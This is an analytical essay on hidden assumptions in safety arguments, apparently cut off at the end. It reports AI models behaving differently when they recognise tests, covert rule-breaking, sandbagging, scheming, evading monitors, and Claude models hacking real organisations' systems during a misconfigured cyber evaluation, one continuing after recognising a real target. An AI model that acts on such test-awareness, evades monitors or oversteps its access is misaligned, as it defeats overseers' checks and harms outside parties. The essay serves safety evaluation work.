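Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. They ask whether a theory or model is adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, so a harmless idealisation doesn't count as a flaw. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test relied on an inadequate model. It left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. To estimate how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues cite research on retractions. It suggests that journals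 would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Some flawed papers escape retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

### The particle colliders

The paper's main case is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, for example by producing a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe, and that the Moon and the stars have survived. A 1999 analysis of this kind, for a collider near New York, put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in it. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than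 the calculated risk.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument after the collider had run for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. They repaired the argument and estimated an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

For the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the harm that people might accept. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, and the end of the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, its probability would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They chose these numbers as an illustration, but they could find no plausible numbers that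 met the limit without substantial further argument. They concluded that the existing report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

The history of the LHC's safety arguments suggests that one in 10,000 was too low an estimate of the chance that such an argument is flawed. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists gave an assurance in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. A report from CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, then relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, but a leading physicist questioned that theory in 2004. CERN commissioned a new analysis, published in 2008, that also drew on observations of stars.

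But the same history is a reason not to set *P*(*X*|not *A*) very high. Each time an argument failed, physicists found other grounds for the same conclusion, and the LHC has since run without causing a catastrophe, though that record can't confirm a risk as low as one in 10 million. Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 analysis for using three arguments in sequence, so that the second matters only if the first fails, and the third only if both do. This reduces the risk most when the arguments don't share a mistake.

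### What if nobody can estimate the terms?

Critics can reply that the correction is useless because nobody can estimate *P*(not *A*) or *P*(*X*|not *A*). Ord and colleagues concede that both are very hard to estimate and that we have very little idea what value to give the second. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, report that two studies used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research and reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls a similar problem "pseudo-quantification". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that rough expert judgements are unavoidable when someone has to choose, and that the engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger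 had no large trials to draw on either.

The critics are right that the formula can't show that a collider's risk is one in a million, because the inputs of one in 1,000 were only suppositions. But anyone who claims that the total risk is below one in a billion must also claim that *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*) is below one in a billion. If nobody can estimate those terms, that claim is unsupported, so the objection counts more against very small risk figures than against doubts about them.

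Software engineers deal with the unknown term by assuming the worst. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who isn't certain of a claim they make about a system. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0003. The most cautious estimate assumes that the probability is 0.0003 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, which gives 0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.03%. This is the same figure as before, but the 1% now measures doubt rather than a share of use.

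Assuming the worst isn't always reasonable. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought a lottery ticket. We may be wrong about how the lottery works, and it may even be rigged, but we have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. Doubting our model therefore gives us no reason to change our estimate of his chance of winning. The robot's case is different because the calculation of its stopping distance is the main reason to think it won't hit someone, so a flaw in that calculation makes a collision more likely.

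### A class for everything else

The objector can also add a class called "everything not on the list", so that every domain error has a name. But this class has no tests, and nobody can count how often it occurs, because staff who record the robot's stops note only what they know to look for. The formula gains a term whose only known upper limit is 1. When Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, he left out the heat from radioactive decay, then undiscovered. He could have added a term for "other sources of heat", but he would have had no figure to put in it.

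Experience of real use can limit this class without anyone having to name its members. If the robots make 10,000 stops in the actual warehouse and hit nothing, the limit of 0.0003 covers leaks, mopping and causes nobody has thought of, because those stops sample the real conditions. But people have to be near the robots while the record builds up, and the record stops being representative when the use changes.

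So the objection is correct about any domain error that someone has identified and bounded. "The floor is wet for at most 1% of stops, and the robot fails in at most 3% of those" is a negligibility claim. The wet floor adds at most 0.03 percentage points to the risk, and a reviewer can compare that with the safety margin. An engineer who writes "the floor is dry" without knowing about the leak has made no such claim, and the safety case contains no figure for *q* or *r*ₒᵤₜ that a reviewer could check.

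## Which idealisations do AI safety arguments make, and have they held?

Safety arguments for AI models commonly rely on three domain assumptions: that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, that harm can arise only by the routes the argument lists, and that the test environment is cut off from the outside world. Developers have started to treat the first as a negligibility claim, by measuring the difference between behaviour in tests and in use and arguing that it is small. They have mostly given no figures for the other two.

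### Does a model behave in tests as it does in use?

An AI model may act differently if something in its instructions suggests a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, ordinary use lies outside the tested domain, however closely the test resembles it in other ways.

A developer can try to bound the effect. Suppose the model behaves harmfully in a share *m* of test runs and recognises the test in a share *a* of them. In the worst case it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so all the harmful behaviour comes from the other runs, where its rate is

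*m*/(1 − *a*).

If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, its rate in use is the same as its rate on the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises a fraction *a* = 0.2 of the tests, the true rate is at most 1.25 times the measured one. With *a* = 0.95, the true rate could be up to 20 times the measured one, and if the model recognises every test, the results set no upper limit on the true rate.

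A clean record becomes weaker evidence in the same way. After 1,000 runs without harmful behaviour, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such behaviour is 0.30%. If the model recognised 36% of the runs as tests, only 640 count, and the limit rises to 0.47%. If it recognised 95%, only 50 count, and the limit is 5.8%.

So moderate awareness weakens a safety argument only slightly if the share *a* includes recognition that the model never mentions and the unrecognised runs are a fair sample of the situations that matter. If a model recognises tests of sabotage but not tests of arithmetic, *a* would be low overall, but the unrecognised runs would give almost no information about sabotage.

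### What models write about being tested

The easiest way to measure this is to count how often a model mentions a test in its answer or its written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. By the formula above, even at the higher rate, harmful behaviour could be at most about a quarter more common than the tests showed. The rise is more worrying than the level, because a set of tests that works for one version of a model may be much less informative about the next.

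The UK's AI Security Institute studied the problem in tests of whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. In each scenario, the model had to improve or monitor an AI system and could deliberately do the job badly. Another model played the user and invented the output of the software tools. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work threatened to replace the model itself, and whether a user was present.

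They found no sabotage. A grading model flagged some runs, but human reviewers judged every flagged run they checked to be a false alarm. The preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

Souly and colleagues also showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from the Institute's everyday use of Anthropic's coding assistant, and asked which was the test. When the test copied an ordinary coding task, most models did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But all the models examined tended to identify the sabotage scenarios as tests.

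The task itself seems to have revealed that this was a test. Models probably don't yet do the high-stakes work in these scenarios, so a model that knows something about its circumstances has good reason to suspect a test. Making the setting more realistic can't remove this clue. Souly and colleagues point out that the clue would do no harm if the same tasks also came up in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there and the test would still be representative. The problem is greatest for rare, dangerous situations, which a safety argument most needs to cover.

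In other tests, models hardly ever mention being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied whether 15 models acknowledge in their reasoning that a hint about someone's preferences influenced them. A judge flagged awareness of being tested in 2.7% of cases when the hint came from the user and 0.9% when it came from a software tool. Eleven of the models stayed below 5% in every condition. The flagged cases didn't account for the study's main result, a difference between the two sources of hints. Without those cases, the difference grew slightly for three models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, also reports extremely low rates but treats them as a lower bound.

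A developer therefore can't quote one rate of evaluation awareness for a model and apply it to every test. Nor do the rates move steadily in one direction. The preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but Anthropic reported in its system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 that stated awareness was "significantly higher than in prior models". (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model.)

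*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

To check whether a model recognises a test without saying so, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", and averaged the difference in activations. The result was a probe, a direction along which they could score any other prompt as more like a test or more like real use. They then scored real conversations and questions from a published honesty test.

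For each of the six open-weight models in the study, the probe at the best layer rated a randomly chosen test question as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet a judging model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The two measures also disagreed about individual prompts, with correlations below 0.19. Counting signs of awareness in what models write may therefore miss most of their recognition of tests.

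But the probe may detect something simpler than recognition, such as the format of the prompt. Questions from a published test are neat and self-contained, while real users ramble and make spelling mistakes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 open-weight models on telling test transcripts from real ones. On the same measure as was used for the probe, the best model scored 71.4%, against 81.9% for people in an earlier study. The researchers then varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 62.2%, and one model dropped from 67.6% to 50.8%, close to chance, apparently because it had been recognising the format.

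If a model responds to the format of a prompt, the safety argument still has a problem when tests and real requests use different formats. This problem is easier to fix, because a developer can rewrite the test questions in the style of real requests. A model that recognises tests by the meaning of the task would still recognise them after the rewriting.

Anthropic's own measurements of activations indicated evaluation awareness in about 29% of the scenarios in an automated audit of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. The summary treats behaviour in the other 71% as the more reliable signal. If the 29% figure is right and the other scenarios are representative, the correction factor is 1/0.71, or about 1.4. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic described awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized" and introduced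 more detailed measurements of it.

### Does recognition change what the model does?

A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that it does. Models took covert actions, such as hiding that they had broken a rule, less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't. The study evaluated a method of training models not to take such actions, and it could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

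Anthropic tried to measure the effect by steering, or changing a model's activations while it runs. If researchers weaken the activations associated with "this is a test" and harmful behaviour rises, the ordinary test results were too favourable. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that steering that model led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat more likely to assist misuse in real conditions than the tests suggested.

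The results for Mythos Preview were similar. Steering increased cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that awareness and reasoning about grading had "only modest behavioral effects", though it called them trends worth watching.

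These findings support the claim that the effect is small, but they come from the developer, and steering may not remove the model's recognition that it is being tested. thezvi notes that steering Opus 4.6 reduced what it wrote about tests but had much less impact on its unstated awareness, so a small change in behaviour could mean only that the intervention was weak. Steering may also remove suspicion that is useful outside tests. Anthropic suggested that wondering about a test might be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the model would be equally wary of a real criminal, and suppressing its suspicion would make it look worse in testing than it is in use.

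Researchers can also change the wording of a prompt instead of the model's activations. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four altered forms. One altered form stated that the situation was real, and another that a grader would assess the answer. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 12.2% of those described as real and 13.2% of those said to be graded. Both statements made the models more cautious, and compliance differed by only one percentage point between them, which is the most direct comparison between a test and reality.

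Some effects were much larger than the average. Of the 140 combinations of a model and an altered form, 21 showed a statistically significant change. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points, while in another case a change of wording lowered compliance by 44 points. When the researchers judged responses only by refusal keywords, they found one significant effect instead of 21. On harmless requests with identical wording, the difference was close to zero, so random variation in the set-up doesn't account for the results.

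In a separate experiment with 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, one small reasoning model flatly refused 16.5% of requests described as real and 10.7% of those described as hypothetical. Its rate of full compliance hardly changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the requests it no longer refused got ambiguous answers instead. A developer who measured only full compliance would therefore have missed the drop in refusals.

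In the models and behaviours that researchers have examined, recognising a test seems to have a modest effect on average. That supports treating the effect as negligible in a safety argument with a wide margin, such as one that a chatbot rarely helps with petty fraud, but not in an argument that a model would never sabotage its developer, where the margin is close to zero and models recognise the tests best. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. Their tests would contain no runs in which the model was that confident, so no correction factor could account for the missing sabotage.

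### Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Theirs is an inability argument, meaning that the model lacks the skill to act on bad goals even if it has them.

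The case depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Let *H* stand for "the model can cause severe harm", *S* for "it has stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans" and *A* for "it has at least basic situational awareness". The argument is then:

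- If *H*, then both *S* and *A*.
- Either not *S* or not *A*.
- Therefore, not *H*.

The argument is logically valid. DeepMind supported the claim that harm requires top human-level stealth by comparing the model to an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cited a consensus of experts for the claim about situational awareness. It used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

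The premise "if *H*, then both *S* and *A*" contains the domain assumption that every route to harm needs both abilities. The safety case covers the real world only if that is true. If some route needs neither ability, the model could cause severe harm even if all the test scores are correct.

### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports the findings of six reviewers with experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, and each worked on the review about one day a week for three months.

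The reviewers first looked for severe harm that had not required stealth, and found it in ordinary software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, causing losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both changes went through authorised channels, and the normal controls didn't stop them.

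CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion.

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", doesn't mention scheming. This weakens the possible defence that both events were accidents, while the safety case is about scheming. Barrett and colleagues recommend either narrowing the claim or adding arguments that cover the other routes to harm. Narrowing it would be the kind of change Musgrave described, and would be legitimate if DeepMind announced it.

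The accidents are also evidence against the narrower claim, though weaker. If an honest mistake in one update can get past ordinary review and cause billions of dollars of damage, a saboteur could try to make a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake. That takes some stealth, but there is little reason to think it takes as much stealth as the most skilled humans have. The reviewers found that DeepMind labelled its support for the premise about human employees "threat modelling and examples" but gave only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

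Situational awareness may be unnecessary for the simpler reason that a model doesn't have to work out where it is running if its instructions, its stored notes or a document from a colleague contain that information. One of the two sources that DeepMind cited for an expert consensus also discusses alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

Barrett and colleagues then drew up their own list of routes to severe harm. In one, a misaligned model writes slightly defective monitoring software, and a more capable successor later benefits from the gaps. In another, which could happen even with a perfectly aligned model, staff rely on AI for so much of their work that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault. A further route begins when an employee mistakenly gives a model too much access, for example through a test environment with connections it should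 not have had. The reviewers judged such human errors moderately plausible without extra protection. These ratings are the opinions of a small group that started from a brainstorm, so they are better evidence that the routes exist than of how likely the routes are.

Feakins and colleagues would expect a list of this kind to come before the safety case. In established safety engineering, people identify the hazards, assess each one and decide how much risk is acceptable. The safety case then reports on that work. DeepMind had considered sabotage of code, research and decisions, but the reviewers found no argument that these three were all that mattered.

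### What did the proxy tests measure?

The review also criticised the tests behind the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the two abilities. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to realise that it could not complete its task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the eleven tests amounted to about three distinct ones. A model might also fail them for lack of persistence or skill with software tools, even if it understood its situation well. Nearly every test took place within a single session, whereas a model in use may accumulate knowledge over many sessions.

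The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. One required the model to cover up its actions, and the other required it to avoid detection by a monitor. Two more tests counted weakly against the claim. In one of these, models influenced people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time, although the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth.

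They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. The tests mostly examined the model by itself, while the deployed system also includes memory, tools, access rights, monitors and people. DeepMind had not said whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

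Because the argument has an "either … or" form, its conclusion survives if one set of tests turns out to be wrong. But as with a plant's two protection channels, a shared cause of error would weaken this protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that each set has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a model. The chance that both are wrong is 1% if the errors are independent, but about 5% if half of each 10% comes from a shared cause. Deliberate underperformance is an obvious candidate, since it would lower a model's results on both sets, and DeepMind itself listed it as an unresolved doubt about each of them.

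The reviewers called DeepMind's evaluations thoughtful and its decision to publish them commendable. They found the case more explicit about its structure and weak points than most public justifications for releasing a model. DeepMind had already identified many of the defeaters they listed. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to the company. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the published review doesn't quote a reply.

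It is also unclear how much DeepMind meant to rely on the safety case. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but the reviewers could not establish whether it had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only a piece of research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper. They refuted the general premise that ordinary oversight prevents anyone without exceptional stealth from causing severe harm, but they did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause such harm. The safety case's conclusion about this model may still be true, but it needs a different argument.

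### Is the test environment cut off from the world?

Developers test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by letting it attack imaginary companies on practice computers. The exercise is harmless if the computers have no connection to real systems. Like the dry floor, this isolation is a domain assumption that someone can check by inspection.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

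In all six runs, the instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that supplied the environment. Neither company had noticed the mistake. The earliest incident dated from April, so the false assumption lasted about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

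The assumption mattered so much because Anthropic had relied on it when leaving out other protections. To find out what a model can do, Anthropic runs these tests without the misuse filters and monitoring it applies to released models. It acknowledged that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and it believes the usual safeguards would have blocked what happened. Boeing's assumption about pilots had similarly lowered the safety requirements for MCAS.

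The false statement was in the model's instructions as well as in the developer's plans. Through most of each run, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Their behaviour differed once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it continued. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
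- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic observed that only the newest of the three models stopped, but warned against drawing conclusions from a few incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

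In these cases, the models believed they were in a test, and that belief led them to do things that would be wrong outside one. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. When the task is to attack, believing that nothing is real removes the main reason for restraint. The direction of the error therefore depends on the task. A model may look safer than it is when it suspects a test of its honesty, but in what it takes to be a hacking exercise, it may look more dangerous than it would be if it knew the targets were real.

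Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models followed the test's instructions while holding a false belief that came from the test itself. That description is fair for most of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, since that model carried on after recognising a real company. Anthropic itself said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever the model believed.

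As with Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX, the problem could have been found beforehand, because checking every connection before the first run would have revealed the internet access. Anthropic listed this check among the measures it and its partner could have taken, along with monitoring the records during the tests. Three months before Anthropic's disclosure, the external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had also described an improperly isolated test environment as a route to harm. They noted that situational awareness and stealth would help a model on this route but are not necessary. The incidents support this, because the models misunderstood their situation and were not trying to hide. However, the damage was far below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

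A rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't enough to call the problem negligible. Four of the six runs came from the same scenario, so the rate depends on how often the developer runs that scenario, and repeating it could have produced many more. Nobody had calculated a rate beforehand, because everyone involved believed it was zero. The rate also doesn't reflect how much harm a single run can do, and one of the other two runs affected 15 real systems.

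Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. In its July disclosure it promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. It was also discussing an independent review in which METR, which evaluates AI models, would have access to all the transcripts. By early September it had also temporarily halted AI training, strengthened its security and made organisational changes, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

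Checking the connections would reveal a missing barrier, as in Anthropic's case, but it would not have been enough for OpenAI, whose test environment had a barrier. When there is a barrier, the developer has to claim that it will hold against the model being tested. That claim depends on how capable the model is at cyberattacks, which the test was supposed to measure.

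## How can idealising assumptions be found and tested?

Nobody can test an assumption until someone has noticed it. Anthropic falsely believed for about three months that its cyber tests had no internet access, although a single check of the connections would have corrected the mistake. Writing out an argument makes its assumptions easier to notice, because the author has to justify each step.

### Steps that substitute one thing for another

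A developer often has evidence about one thing but needs to know about another. Barrett and colleagues (2025) call the step from one to the other a substitution, which turns "something measured" into "something useful". In their invented cyber case, the evidence is that no new type of cyberattack has ever caused more than $1 billion of harm in the seven days after its detection. The developer concludes that no new attack made possible by AI will do so either. This step needs a side-claim that attacks with AI will be no worse than attacks without it. Once the developer writes down that side-claim, a reviewer can ask whether an AI could attack a thousand companies in the time a human gang needs for ten.

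Three substitutions are common in arguments about AI. Developers substitute a proxy for a property, such as a score on hacking exercises for the ability to attack a power station. They substitute tests for real use. They also substitute a human for an AI, as Google DeepMind did when it compared its model to an employee who might sabotage the company. For each substitution, the reviewer can list how the substitute differs from the real thing and ask whether any of these differences could change the conclusion.

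Engineers in other fields do the same with simulations. *Justifying the Dependability and Security of Business-Critical Blockchain-based Applications* (2021) allows an engineer to argue about a simulated system in place of the real one, but requires a separate claim that the two are equivalent, unless this is trivial. That exception is risky because people tend not to write down an equivalence that nobody doubts.

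Companies' published safety frameworks often don't give this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% for how clearly it set out its essential assumptions. The company acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but left the details to other documents. The assessment lists some assumptions that automated monitoring of a model might need: that the model's written reasoning is faithful, that the red team is expert enough, and that the monitor and the model don't collude. All three are side-claims that support the step from "the monitor raised no alarm" to "the model did nothing harmful".

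When several companies supply the parts of a system, they can also find assumptions by comparing their arguments. In the scheme that Adler and Klaes describe, each supplier lists what its component guarantees and what it demands from the rest of the system, and the manufacturer matches demands with guarantees. If no component can meet a demand, such as an infrared camera's demand for suitable clothing, the manufacturer has to pass it on to the operator.

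### Looking for what the argument leaves out

Engineers have developed several methods that prompt people to think of conditions nobody has mentioned. Comparing written claims doesn't help find these conditions.

The British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant's design and applies a fixed list of guidewords to the purpose of each part. The guidewords include "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "late" and "other than". For a coolant pipe, the team might consider a blockage under "no" and coolant flowing backwards under "reverse". The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what would happen next.

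Barrett and colleagues (2026) propose applying guidewords to every claim, piece of evidence, assumption and idealisation in a safety case. For the claim that the warehouse floor is dry, "other than" might suggest oil or spilt powder, and "late" might lead someone to ask about the evening, when the cleaners mop. For the claim that a developer can shut down an AI model, "part of" might suggest a shutdown that reaches only some copies of it. Barrett and colleagues tried out their wider method on an imaginary robot maker that uses an AI agent to write software. One doubt they raised was that taking the agent offline doesn't affect code already in shipped products. They haven't yet tested whether a guideword review finds more problems than an ordinary one.

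Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, begins with the losses that people want to prevent. Nancy Leveson, who also ran the experiment on independently written programs, developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands and the feedback. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

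- doesn't give the command;
- gives it when it shouldn't;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

They then look for reasons the controller might do this even when every component is working. A common reason is that it has wrong information about what it controls.

The warehouse robot could stop braking too soon if its software calculates speed from the rotation of the wheels. On a wet floor, the brakes may lock the wheels while the robot is still sliding, so the software calculates a speed of zero and releases the brakes. The analysts can discover this problem by asking how the software could be wrong about the speed, even if nobody had thought about wet floors. STPA also treats people as controllers, so the diagram would include the supervisor who decides when the cleaners mop, and the analysts would ask whether she knows when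 the robots are running.

These methods can produce more assumptions than anyone has time to test. RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army to identify the important ones. An assumption is "load-bearing" if its failure would force a significant change of plan, and "vulnerable" if it could fail during the period the plan covers. The robot's stopping calculation contains assumptions with different combinations of these properties:

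| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity is 9.81 m/s² | Yes | No |
| The sensor responds instantly | Not for delays up to 80 milliseconds | Yes, it is already false |
| The floor is dry | Yes | Yes |

Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For each one, they choose signposts, which are events that would show the assumption beginning to fail, such as a damp patch below the roof. They also choose shaping actions to keep the assumption true, such as repairing the roof, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure, such as a lower speed limit. Barrett and colleagues (2025) similarly rank doubts about a safety case by how much each would reduce confidence in the top claim, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve.

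The vulnerability rating is the weak point of RAND's method, because the people who rate an assumption may be the ones who believe it. The officials who assumed that nobody would run a Patriot battery for very long would probably have rated that assumption as safe. A team can reduce this risk by asking people who work with the system, before anyone rates the assumption, how it could fail.

### What developers do in practice

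*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers rarely search for assumptions this systematically. It reports interviews with 22 people who work on machine learning, including engineers, data scientists and managers. Most of them looked for assumptions only after a surprise. One technical lead said the team checked whether the data had given away the answers only after a model did much better than expected. This habit is dangerous in safety work because people expect the system to pass, so a false assumption that helps it pass causes no surprise.

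The interviewees mostly recorded assumptions in informal lists or logs, without noting which conclusion each one supported. One used to rewrite assumptions until they were short and clear, but later couldn't remember what they had meant. A data scientist treated the safety reports published with language models as mere "terms and conditions". Mothilal and colleagues recommend recording each assumption with its "target", the conclusion it is meant to support. A reviewer of a safety case needs the target too, because an assumption that is negligible for one conclusion can invalidate another. The interviewees were volunteers selected for their experience, and 18 of the 22 worked in the Global North, so the study can't show how common these habits are.

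Software can help find assumptions that people have already written down. Yang, Liang and Ma (2024), in *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions*, collected 15,354 sentences from the online records of TensorFlow and Keras, two sets of tools for building AI models. A third of the sentences stated an assumption using a word such as "assume". Another third might contain one, such as a guess or an expectation, and the rest contained none. The researchers trained a small language model, ALBERT, on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the others. They also asked general-purpose chatbots to sort the test sentences using definitions of the three categories.

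ALBERT achieved an F1 score of 0.958, where 1 is perfect. The score falls when a program flags sentences it shouldn't or misses ones it should flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.886 and GPT-4 scored 0.765, but these are older models and current ones would probably do better.

One reason to expect worse results in ordinary use is that the three groups of sentences came largely from different sources. Most of the explicit assumptions came from discussions of problems, most of the possible ones from proposed changes to the code, and most of the other sentences from notes on completed changes. Based on the published counts, someone who knew only each sentence's source could sort 77% of them correctly, so ALBERT may have learned partly to recognise the style of each source.

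Assumptions are also much rarer in real records than in the test. The two projects' records contain more than a million sentences, of which about 5,100 state an explicit assumption. Suppose a program finds 96% of these and wrongly flags 2% of all other sentences. It would flag about 4,900 real assumptions and 19,900 false ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. Checking the flagged sentences might still take less time than reading all million.

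The more serious limitation is that Yang and colleagues left out implicit assumptions, which people hold but haven't written down or which a reader has to infer. If nobody had written down the belief that Ariane 5 would fly like Ariane 4, a program that searches for the word "assume" would not have found it.

### Testing whether a factor is negligible

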